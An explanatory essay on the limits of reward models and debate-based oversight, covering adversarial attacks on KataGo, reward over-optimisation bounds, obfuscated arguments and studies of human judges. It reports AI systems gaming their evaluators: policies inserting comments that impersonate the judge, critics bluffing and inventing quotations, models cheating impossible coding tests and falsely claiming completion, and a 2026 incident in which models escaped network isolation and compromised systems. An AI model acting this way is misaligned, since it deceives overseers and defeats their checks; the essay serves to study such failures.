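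The second defence made attacks harder. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. An adversary trained from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the program's training computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The drawback was that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Future methods may need less computation to find attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent fails, without training an adversary.

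The transformer experiment tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolutional networks learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns, which fail on large rings. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only itself may never try an attack that it cannot already evaluate.

Debate could have a similar problem when both debaters are copies of one model, because both may miss the same flaw, and then neither would point it out to the judge.

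### Easy positions that the network got wrong

People who expect reward models to work can point to how much the networks learned. A network plays Go at a professional level with a single pass and at a superhuman level with a modest search. Critics can answer that this skill in ordinary games did not reveal the networks' vulnerability to the ring attack, and that a much smaller training run, similar to the training of a policy, was enough to find the attack.

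However, the attack is not evidence that the network failed because the questions were PSPACE-hard. Tseng and colleagues describe the attacked positions as easy for a person to handle, and people can teach a novice the defence. KataGo's network could also learn to judge the rings it had trained on. It failed on new ones because its training had not prepared it for them, and that weakness would exist even if P equalled PSPACE.

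Critics therefore cannot cite KataGo's defeats as evidence that efficient models fail because verdicts take a lot of computation. The defeats also undercut the assumption, among those who expect success, that a network will give reliable verdicts whenever they take little computation. Testing hardness would require positions built from quantified formulas on larger and larger boards, to see whether the computation needed to judge them correctly grows exponentially.

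Go also differs from debate in ways that should make its evaluators more reliable. The rules always determine the winner of a finished game, whereas a human judge can choose the wrong debater. The board's size is fixed, so an adversary has at most 361 points to choose from for each stone, while a policy in a debate can write any text. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in other areas.

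In other respects, KataGo had a harder task than a reward model would. KataGo can lose a whole game by misjudging one group, while a wrong score from a reward model affects only one of many training labels. The adversaries also trained against fixed copies of KataGo, but developers could keep retraining a reward model on new debates about the policy's latest outputs. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the program keeps learning while an adversary attacks it, but they did not test it.

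## How training changes the questions a reward model sees

The Go adversaries won by steering KataGo into positions that ordinary games rarely contain. Training a policy can likewise expose a reward model to unusual outputs, even when nobody intends an attack. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. Debaters similarly choose which subquestions a judge has to answer, and each does best by choosing ones that the judge will answer in its favour. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far lower than the error rate on the outputs and questions that come up afterwards.

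### Natural and induced distributions

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) distinguishes two distributions of questions. A natural distribution might be the questions that people normally receive. The induced distribution consists of the questions that trained debaters bring to a person at the end of their debates. People could be right on 99.9% of the natural distribution and wrong on most of the induced one if the debaters learned to steer towards the kinds of question that make up the other 0.1%.

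Developers can always sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may have no way to sample the natural one. Sampling questions does not reveal which answers are wrong, so any limit on human error is still an assumption. Irving assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

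He then describes a debate that allows for such errors. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate until they reach questions that a person can answer.
3. If Bob's rule marks one of those questions, he may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

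Suppose Alice's claim is false and she could win only because people make mistakes. People get at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers, which makes Alice lose. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when some argument for her claim survives every change Bob is allowed to make.

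A rule covering all possible questions would be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking him, as each question comes up, whether to mark it. The judge resets Cliff after every answer to keep the rule consistent. The judge also tests him on a sample from μ to check that he does not mark too many questions. Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, and Irving has only a partial idea of how to avoid this.

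In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested that, on some questions, developers could compare ordinary answers with more accurate ones from larger teams with more time and expertise. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. This second method finds the largest error rate the system can allow for while still making progress, which may be smaller than the rate at which people actually err.

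Wei Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems to fail. In it, the person is replaced with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, the debate is about one particular program, and μ is uniform over all programs. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question under debate, as he does in the version with Cliff. Irving did not discuss the example in his reply.

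The difficulty extends beyond oracles. If 0.5% of the questions people receive concern employment law and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite every answer about employment law. Alice could then win a dispute about a dismissal only with an argument that uses none of those answers. Developers could avoid this by defining μ separately for each dispute, but they would then have to make the much stronger assumption that people rarely err on the questions within any single dispute.

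Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that the chance of human error also depends on whether the person is tired, rushed or being manipulated. A debater's choice of words can therefore cause errors on questions the person would normally answer correctly.

### How far the error rate can rise

A simple bound limits the damage when training does not change the distribution too much. Suppose a reward model is wrong on a fraction ε of outputs from a distribution *p*, and training replaces *p* with *q*. If *B* is the set of outputs that the reward model gets wrong, its new error rate is

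*q*(*B*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) ≤ ε × (the largest value of *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over the outputs *y* in *B*. The fraction *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) is called the density ratio. If training makes no output more than ten times as common as before, the error rate can rise at most tenfold.

The bound is easy to apply to best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the *n*, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its original probability. The density ratio is therefore at most *n*. For a reward model with an error rate of 0.1%, the limits are as follows:

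| Answers to choose from | Bound on the error rate | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100% | More than 99.9% |

In the worst case, the reward model scores every answer it misjudges above every answer it judges correctly. It then picks a misjudged answer whenever the *n* answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Real reward models should do better, because some of their mistakes are low scores for good answers, and selecting the highest-scoring answer makes those mistakes rarer.

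Reinforcement learning has no such general cap. Best-of-*n* sampling can select a misjudged output only if the original policy happens to produce it, whereas each reinforcement learning update changes the policy that produces the next batch of outputs. An output that was originally one in a billion can become common if a series of small changes leads to it and each change raises the score.

Developers often restrain the policy with a penalty on its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. This is the average of log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Because it averages logarithms, it can stay small even if some ratios are enormous. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 nats at *n* = 100. An arbitrary policy with the same divergence could produce misjudged outputs 62% of the time, compared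 with at most 9.5% for best-of-100, and a policy with a divergence of 6.9 nats could produce them every time.

A strong enough penalty limits the density ratio when the scores have a fixed range. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances score against divergence multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ). For scores between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed exp(1/λ). This bound is about 7 when λ = 0.5, but about 22,000 when λ = 0.1, which is far too high to be useful with an error rate of 0.1%. In practice, policies may also fall short of this optimum.

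### Low average error and large losses

The error rate counts wrong verdicts, but developers also care about regret, which is how much worse the resulting policy is than the best one available. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees low regret. They also proved that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a policy that is optimal according to the reward model but has high regret. Penalties for moving away from the original policy did not remove the problem.

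Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a formula for the possible loss. They measure the reward model's mean squared error, *e*², on the original policy's answers, and compare the result of any selection method with a better policy. The coverage number *C* is the density ratio of the better policy to the original one, averaged over the better policy's answers. For any selection method, there are a true reward and a reward model with that error for which the regret is at least

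¼ √(*C* × *e*²).

Suppose the original policy gives the best answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that always gives that answer has *C* = 10,000. If the reward model's typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, then *e*² is 0.0001 and the regret can be at least 0.25. More samples do not remove this limit. The reward model's score for such a rare answer barely affects the average error, so a low average error does not establish whether a rare answer with a high score is excellent or overrated.

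Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* on grade-school mathematics problems. As the reward model chose from more answers, accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers kept rising. The researchers proposed a method that limits how far selection can favour answers that the original policy rarely gives, and proved that its performance does not decline as the number of samples grows.

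Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ordinary best-of-*n*. They judged it by how often its answers beat the original policy's, and measured the reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical answers. By these measures, best-of-*n* is optimal if developers choose *n* well, although it still gets worse when *n* is too large. Choosing *n* well is hard without reliable labels, which developers lack when they use debate.

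### When a few errors are extremely large

The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits a reward model's score into the output's true value and an error. It shows that the outcome depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

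Suppose the original policy scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy can score above *t* with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behave like the original, which adds at least 10 to the average score. With *t* = 10,000, it does this once in 1,000 outputs, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.01 nats. With *t* = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, even if the outputs are no better than before. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

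The outlook is better if errors have light tails and are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty in this case makes the policy's true value rise without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. They acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of the true value in practice.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found the scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and would have taken about 13 nats. The result covers only two fairly small reward models, and a light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

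A reward model whose verdict is the probability that an answer is correct can be wrong by at most 1, so it cannot fail in this way, though it can still approve too many bad answers.

For rewards without such a limit, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios. At its most extreme setting, it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio. They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores stretched to create extreme values. A KL penalty gave unstable results, while the stronger Rényi penalties kept the training score more closely in line with the score from a better reward model. They created the heavy tails artificially because common reward models appeared to have light tails on ordinary prompts.

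### Over-optimisation in language models

The standard early measurements of these effects come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to define which answers were good. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

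The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-*n*, the formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β, so the whole gain is lost at four times the divergence that gives the best result. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

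Larger proxies and more training data both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, since it did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the same divergence in nats does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

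In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since derived a law that includes the amount of preference data. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97–99% of the variation in results and held for both best-of-*n* and a second optimisation method. Such laws could help developers decide how much data to collect before optimising further, provided they can estimate the constants without a gold model.

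### Chosen pixels in the MNIST debate game

In those experiments, the policy's outputs changed, but nobody presented arguments to the reward model. Irving and colleagues studied what happens when debaters choose a judge's evidence, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from four or six non-black pixels chosen at random. In the debate, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

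Both players used a search program with full access to the judge, so they could look for pixels that would mislead it. The researchers ran one version in which the liar had to name a digit at the start, and another in which the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table gives the percentage of images on which the right digit won.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, any wrong digit counts | Debate, liar names a digit |
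|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge never trained on chosen pixels, but it was more accurate on them than on random ones. So an induced distribution can be easier than the original if an honest player helps choose it. Part of the rise in the last column occurs because the judge has to compare only two digits. But accuracy also rose by 11.5 and 15 points in the middle column, where the judge still considers all ten.

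The judge's remaining errors in the debates were less evenly spread than its errors on random pixels, which covered many pairs of digits. Successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rules allowed players to reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. A developer who tested the judge on random pixels would have had no reason to expect this weakness.

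The setup favoured the honest player in one respect by giving both players equal access to the judge and the same search. Irving and colleagues also caution that they did not design debate to solve robustness problems, and they expect developers to need other methods alongside it.

### Training a language model through debate

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can protect a judge throughout a full reinforcement learning run. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and half were held out for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

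In debate training, a copy of the policy acted as the critic, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes against the solution. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on rewards based on known answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
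| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. The two-point difference is small and matters less than what happened after the peak. In the baseline, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Developers without known answers could not tell when to stop training the baseline, so they would probably train past its best point.

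The baseline policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not appear in debate training, though the debate-trained policy still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

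The critic also produced misleading inputs. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Matters got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the policy made the judge more reliable again, bringing its accuracy close to what the normal judge reached with one critique.

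Some of the delay in exploiting the judge may simply have occurred because debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The experiment also covered only one subject, which has definite answers. It tested how a judge that reads transcripts holds up under training. The harder case, which it did not test, is a reward model trained to predict debate's verdicts without a critique.

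### How much retraining can repair

The density-ratio bound shows why it helps to keep retraining the reward model on debates about the policy's latest outputs. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 0.1% of outputs, and developers twice train the policy to imitate its own best-of-10 answers. Some outputs could become 100 times as common, and the reward model could be wrong on up to 10% of what the policy now produces. If developers retrain the reward model after the first round and bring its error rate back to 0.1%, the error rate after the second round is at most 1%.

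Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If *k* reward models each cover an equal part of the distance *d*, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. Going from one reward model to ten adds 2.3β*d*, and going from ten to a hundred adds the same amount again. They assumed, without testing, that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The formula must also fail for very large *k*.

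Retraining does not reduce losses that the α term captures, such as losses from random noise in the scores. If the noise is independent of true quality and normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any increase in the score reflects higher quality. A new reward model with equally noisy scores would have the same problem.

The new labels also have to be right, because the reward model will learn any mistakes the judge makes when misled by arguments. Retraining also always lags behind the policy, which changes again as soon as it trains on the new scores. The successive defences of KataGo had this weakness. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working for longer than regular reward model updates as models become more capable, but they did not compare the two.

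### Telling shift from hardness

Like KataGo's defeats, several of these failures would occur even if P equalled PSPACE. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments was a network that scored an answer in one pass, so its verdicts took little computation. The largest proxy had half as many parameters, and optimisation still exposed differences between the two. Impersonating the judge is not computationally hard either. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic's model to classify a fixed set of solutions, with the true answers as labels, and it learned to do so accurately. A model of that size could therefore recognise many wrong solutions in a single pass through the problem and the answer, with some hidden reasoning.

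The errors on 8s and 9s in the MNIST game probably have a different cause. If the revealed pixels fit both a 5 and an 8, the judge cannot determine the digit, however much computation it uses.

One can write a reward model's error rate on the induced distribution as a sum of two parts:

error rate = (lowest error rate possible with that much computation) + (the rest).

The first part of the original model's error comes from hardness, and the second comes from the change in distribution and imperfect training. Nobody knows how to calculate the first part, but retraining gives an upper limit on it. If a retrained model of the same size disagrees with debate on 2% of new outputs, then hardness accounts for at most 2 percentage points of the original model's error. If retraining fails, the verdicts may be too hard to compute, but the developers may also have used too few examples or a poor training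 method.

Training can also increase the first part by moving the distribution towards harder questions. A policy could multiply two large primes and base its answer on a claim about the smaller one that the reward model could check only by factoring the product. The policy would gain from this only if the reward model approved claims it could not check. Debate might not expose a false claim, since a critic with the same abilities could not factor the product either. Obfuscated arguments rely on the same weakness in ordinary reasoning.

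## The argument that safety-relevant questions are the hard ones

Critics of the case for efficient reward models can accept that most questions are easy. They argue that the exceptions include most of the questions that matter for safety:

1. Harm comes mainly from bad outputs that the reward model approves, not from good ones that it rejects.
2. Developers correct the errors that are cheap to find. The wrong approvals that remain gather where a correct verdict takes a lot of computation or expertise.
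3. A capable AI system can produce such cases on purpose, because posing a hard problem can take far less work than solving it.
4. Average accuracy hides these cases. If 1% of outputs are dangerous, a reward model that approves all of them can still be right 99% of the time.

If this argument is right, the worst-case bound matters even though it guarantees errors in only a tiny share of cases, because training a policy amounts to searching for those errors. The second step needs the most support, since KataGo's mistakes about ring-shaped groups persisted through years of public use even though people find those positions easy to judge.

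### Rare, costly and hard

Discussions of the hard tail often conflate four properties of a question: it is rare, a wrong verdict on it would be harmful, it is hard for the reward model, and it is hard for everyone. A question can have some of these properties without the others.

| Question | Rare | Costly if wrong | Hard for the reward model | Hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the simple arithmetic in this Latin letter right? | Yes | No | No | No |
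| Will this command delete files that a company needs? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is this practice problem solved correctly, if the solution includes a comment posing as the judge? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can White force a win from the opening position in chess? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The third example comes from Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where almost all the policy's solutions eventually contained such comments. A person could ignore them. In the last example, the reward model also fails, because "everyone" includes it.

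Rare, high-stakes and hard questions each need a different remedy. Developers can search for rare questions deliberately, since a random test of 1,000 outputs has less than a 10% chance of including a type that makes up 1 in 10,000. They can check high-stakes decisions more carefully. For a question that only the reward model finds hard, they can use a larger model, a critic or a person. If every evaluator finds it hard, they have to avoid relying on the answer.

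The critics' argument requires safety-relevant questions to be hard for the reward model more often than expected by chance, but not necessarily hard for everyone.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debates between people provide the best evidence that hard cases are easy to make. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

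Suppose, for example, Alice claims that 221, which is 13 × 17, is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 15. Alice therefore makes four claims: 221 has no factor from 2 to 5, none from 6 to 8, none from 9 to 11 and none from 12 to 14.

Bob can show that Alice is wrong without finding a factor of 221. By Fermat's little theorem, if 221 were prime, dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 16, so one of Alice's claims must be false. The test doesn't show which one, so Bob has to try possible factors until he reaches 13.

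That search quickly becomes impossible as the numbers grow. Suppose someone multiplies two primes of 1,024 bits each and gives the debaters only the product. The smaller prime could be any of up to 2¹⁰²³ numbers. Alice splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor, then does the same with whichever half Bob disputes. After 1,000 rounds, at most about 8 million numbers remain, and the judge can try them all. In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half to dispute, because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. Here he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 1,000 times in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

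Bob can claim that Alice's argument contains a mistake somewhere, but Alice can claim the same about his proof that the number is not prime. If the judge checks individual steps, every step in Bob's proof is right, and so is almost every step in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in his short proof would be easy to find, whereas a factor would be hard to find. The claim is also easy to judge, since a reward model that could run Fermat's test would reject it without reading the debate. An obfuscated argument can therefore make a transcript less useful than the question alone, although a transcript usually helps.

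### A recipe for hiding the error

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim *F*. Alice chooses a statement *A* that she thinks is 50% likely to be true. She then argues for two claims, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true. Bob knows that one of them is wrong, but not which.

Alice defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*. With *X* → *Y* standing for "if *X*, then *Y*", she now has four claims, of which exactly one is false:

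| Facts | False claim |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* → *A* |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | (*B* → *A*) → *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | *C* → (*A* → *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* → (*A* → *F*)) → (*A* → *F*) |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, only one of which is false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and a judge who checked 1,000 at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Alice never has to write them all out, because the debate follows a single branch.

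In a real debate, the statements also have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano recommend subclaims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments could look much the same. Two of them had around 30 points each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point for the honest side to win. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence that the flaws are hard to find comes mainly from the debaters.

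Rejecting every long and complicated argument would stop the dishonest debater but also many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem for AI, where a computation can be short in a form the AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form a person can judge.

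Amplification has a similar weakness. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the result can look just like a good decomposition unless someone expands the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, judges can trust debate only for problems in the class MA. A "yes" answer to such a problem has an argument of polynomial length that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. Most theorists expect MA to equal NP, in which case a long debate would let a judge decide no more problems than reading one agent's evidence would. Researchers have since designed protocols that defeat obfuscation for some kinds of argument.

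When an obfuscated argument wins, the recorded verdict is wrong, and giving the reward model more computation would not correct it.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

Wrong approvals can also concentrate on a model's mistakes without deliberate obfuscation. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

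GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants scored 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75% without catching any of its 12 mistakes. If the model had got 47 questions right, the same person would have scored 98%, again without catching a mistake. An evaluator's accuracy can therefore rise as models improve, even if the evaluator contributes nothing.

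The participants rejected some of GPT-4's answers, but since they scored slightly lower than GPT-4, they must on average have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. Their research also raised their confidence in both its right and wrong answers, though less for the wrong ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions supplied for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

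Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they exchanged none. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy beats the person or the model alone but gives no way to detect the model's errors.

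The study supports the fourth step of the critics' argument, that a high average can hide the cases that matter. It gives less support to the idea that those cases take a lot of computation. Experts had verified the answers, so the questions were hard for the participants but not for everyone. The participants were also laypeople, and Recchia and colleagues tested only simple forms of assistance in their main experiment. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the language model alone scored 75%, people who could question it scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's score, and a longer debate might have helped more.

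### Research that nobody can reliably mark

The problem is harder when experts do not know the right answers either. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents do the research that establishes whether the next generation of AI is safe. Some of this research involves tasks without clear criteria for success, which they call "fuzzy". A fuzzy task can be easy, such as deciding whether an image contains a bus, but it is hard to decide what an honesty test shows about how a much more capable system will behave.

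Training on people's judgements of the hard tasks rewards research that looks right to reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. AI systems may also make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might use a file name that no human researcher would have chosen, which reveals to a model that it is being tested.

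A collection of sound papers can also produce a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 1 in 10 million. If the risk instead comes from one assumption that all ten share, that chance is 20%. Agents with the same training may share many such assumptions without anyone knowing.

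Scientists often correct mistakes like these through later experiments, as physicists did when they abandoned the ether, a substance thought to carry light. Developers may not get the chance to correct a mistake that leads them to release a dangerous system.

This is mostly an argument about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. But they concede that many such errors are currently quite easy to catch. Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects that researchers can check some alignment research through experiments or formal methods, and suggests using a lot of that research to help automate the rest safely.

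The worst-case bound concerns functions with definite right answers, so it does not directly apply to fuzzy tasks. Even if developers had an efficient algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, they could not use it to decide how much weight to give an experiment, and they would still have no reliable labels for training a reward model.

### When to assume the worst

Whether developers should plan for the worst case depends partly on what produces the questions. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several reasons for pessimism that people often confuse. One is that something is optimising against you. If an AI system with harmful aims has to get its plans past ten clever reviewers, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if such plans are a small share of all possible plans.

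The situation is different when outcomes come from a process that selects neither for nor against harm. Shlegeris gives the example of the training algorithm that produces an AI model. The algorithm does not specifically search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might find, not just on whether one exists.

Reward models fall between these two cases. Training optimises against them even if the policy has no harmful aims, but it can reinforce only what the policy tries. A policy that deliberately looked for errors in the reward model could find some that trial and error would miss. The worst-case bound covers both kinds of error, as well as errors that no feasible search would find.

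People also work on bad cases that they don't think are likely. Cryptographers assume that someone is intercepting every message, because a system that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening. Shlegeris adds that effort matters most when success is uncertain. If the chance of success follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, a little progress raises it about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may therefore do the most good by preparing for a situation worse than the one they expect. These are reasons to study hard cases, but they aren't evidence of how often such cases will arise for a reward model.

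Paul Christiano bases his research method on worst-case thinking. He proposes a way to train AI, looks for a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system, and then tries to change the proposal to rule that story out. This can be faster because it is often easier to think of one possible failure than to establish how a system will usually behave. A training method with no plausible failure story might also work for future systems whose details nobody yet knows. In 2021, he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a training method for which he could think of no such story.

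Christiano's worst case is less demanding than the one in complexity theory because it includes only failures consistent with what is known about the world, while the theorems cover every possible input. Researchers therefore have to judge which failures are plausible. If they set the bar very low, they might reject every method, but a high bar might exclude the failures that matter. Rohin Shah, though broadly supportive, said that he could not apply the approach because he did not share Christiano's sense of what counted as plausible.

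### Harmful acts that are easy to recognise

The critics' argument is weakest where harm is obvious. For example, anyone who understands a command that deletes a database can see that it will do damage. A reward model may need very little computation to reject such a command, provided the command appears in its input and the model has learned to recognise it.

A serious incident in July 2026 helps to test whether harmful behavior is also hard to judge. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

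The acts do not seem to have been hard to judge. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong page about the incident, quotes one agent that refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says that its product guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. This is the company's claim about its own safeguards, made after the event, but it is consistent with the agent's reaction.

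Evidence also suggests that people had not examined the behaviour closely enough. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI now plans to monitor more of its models' written reasoning.

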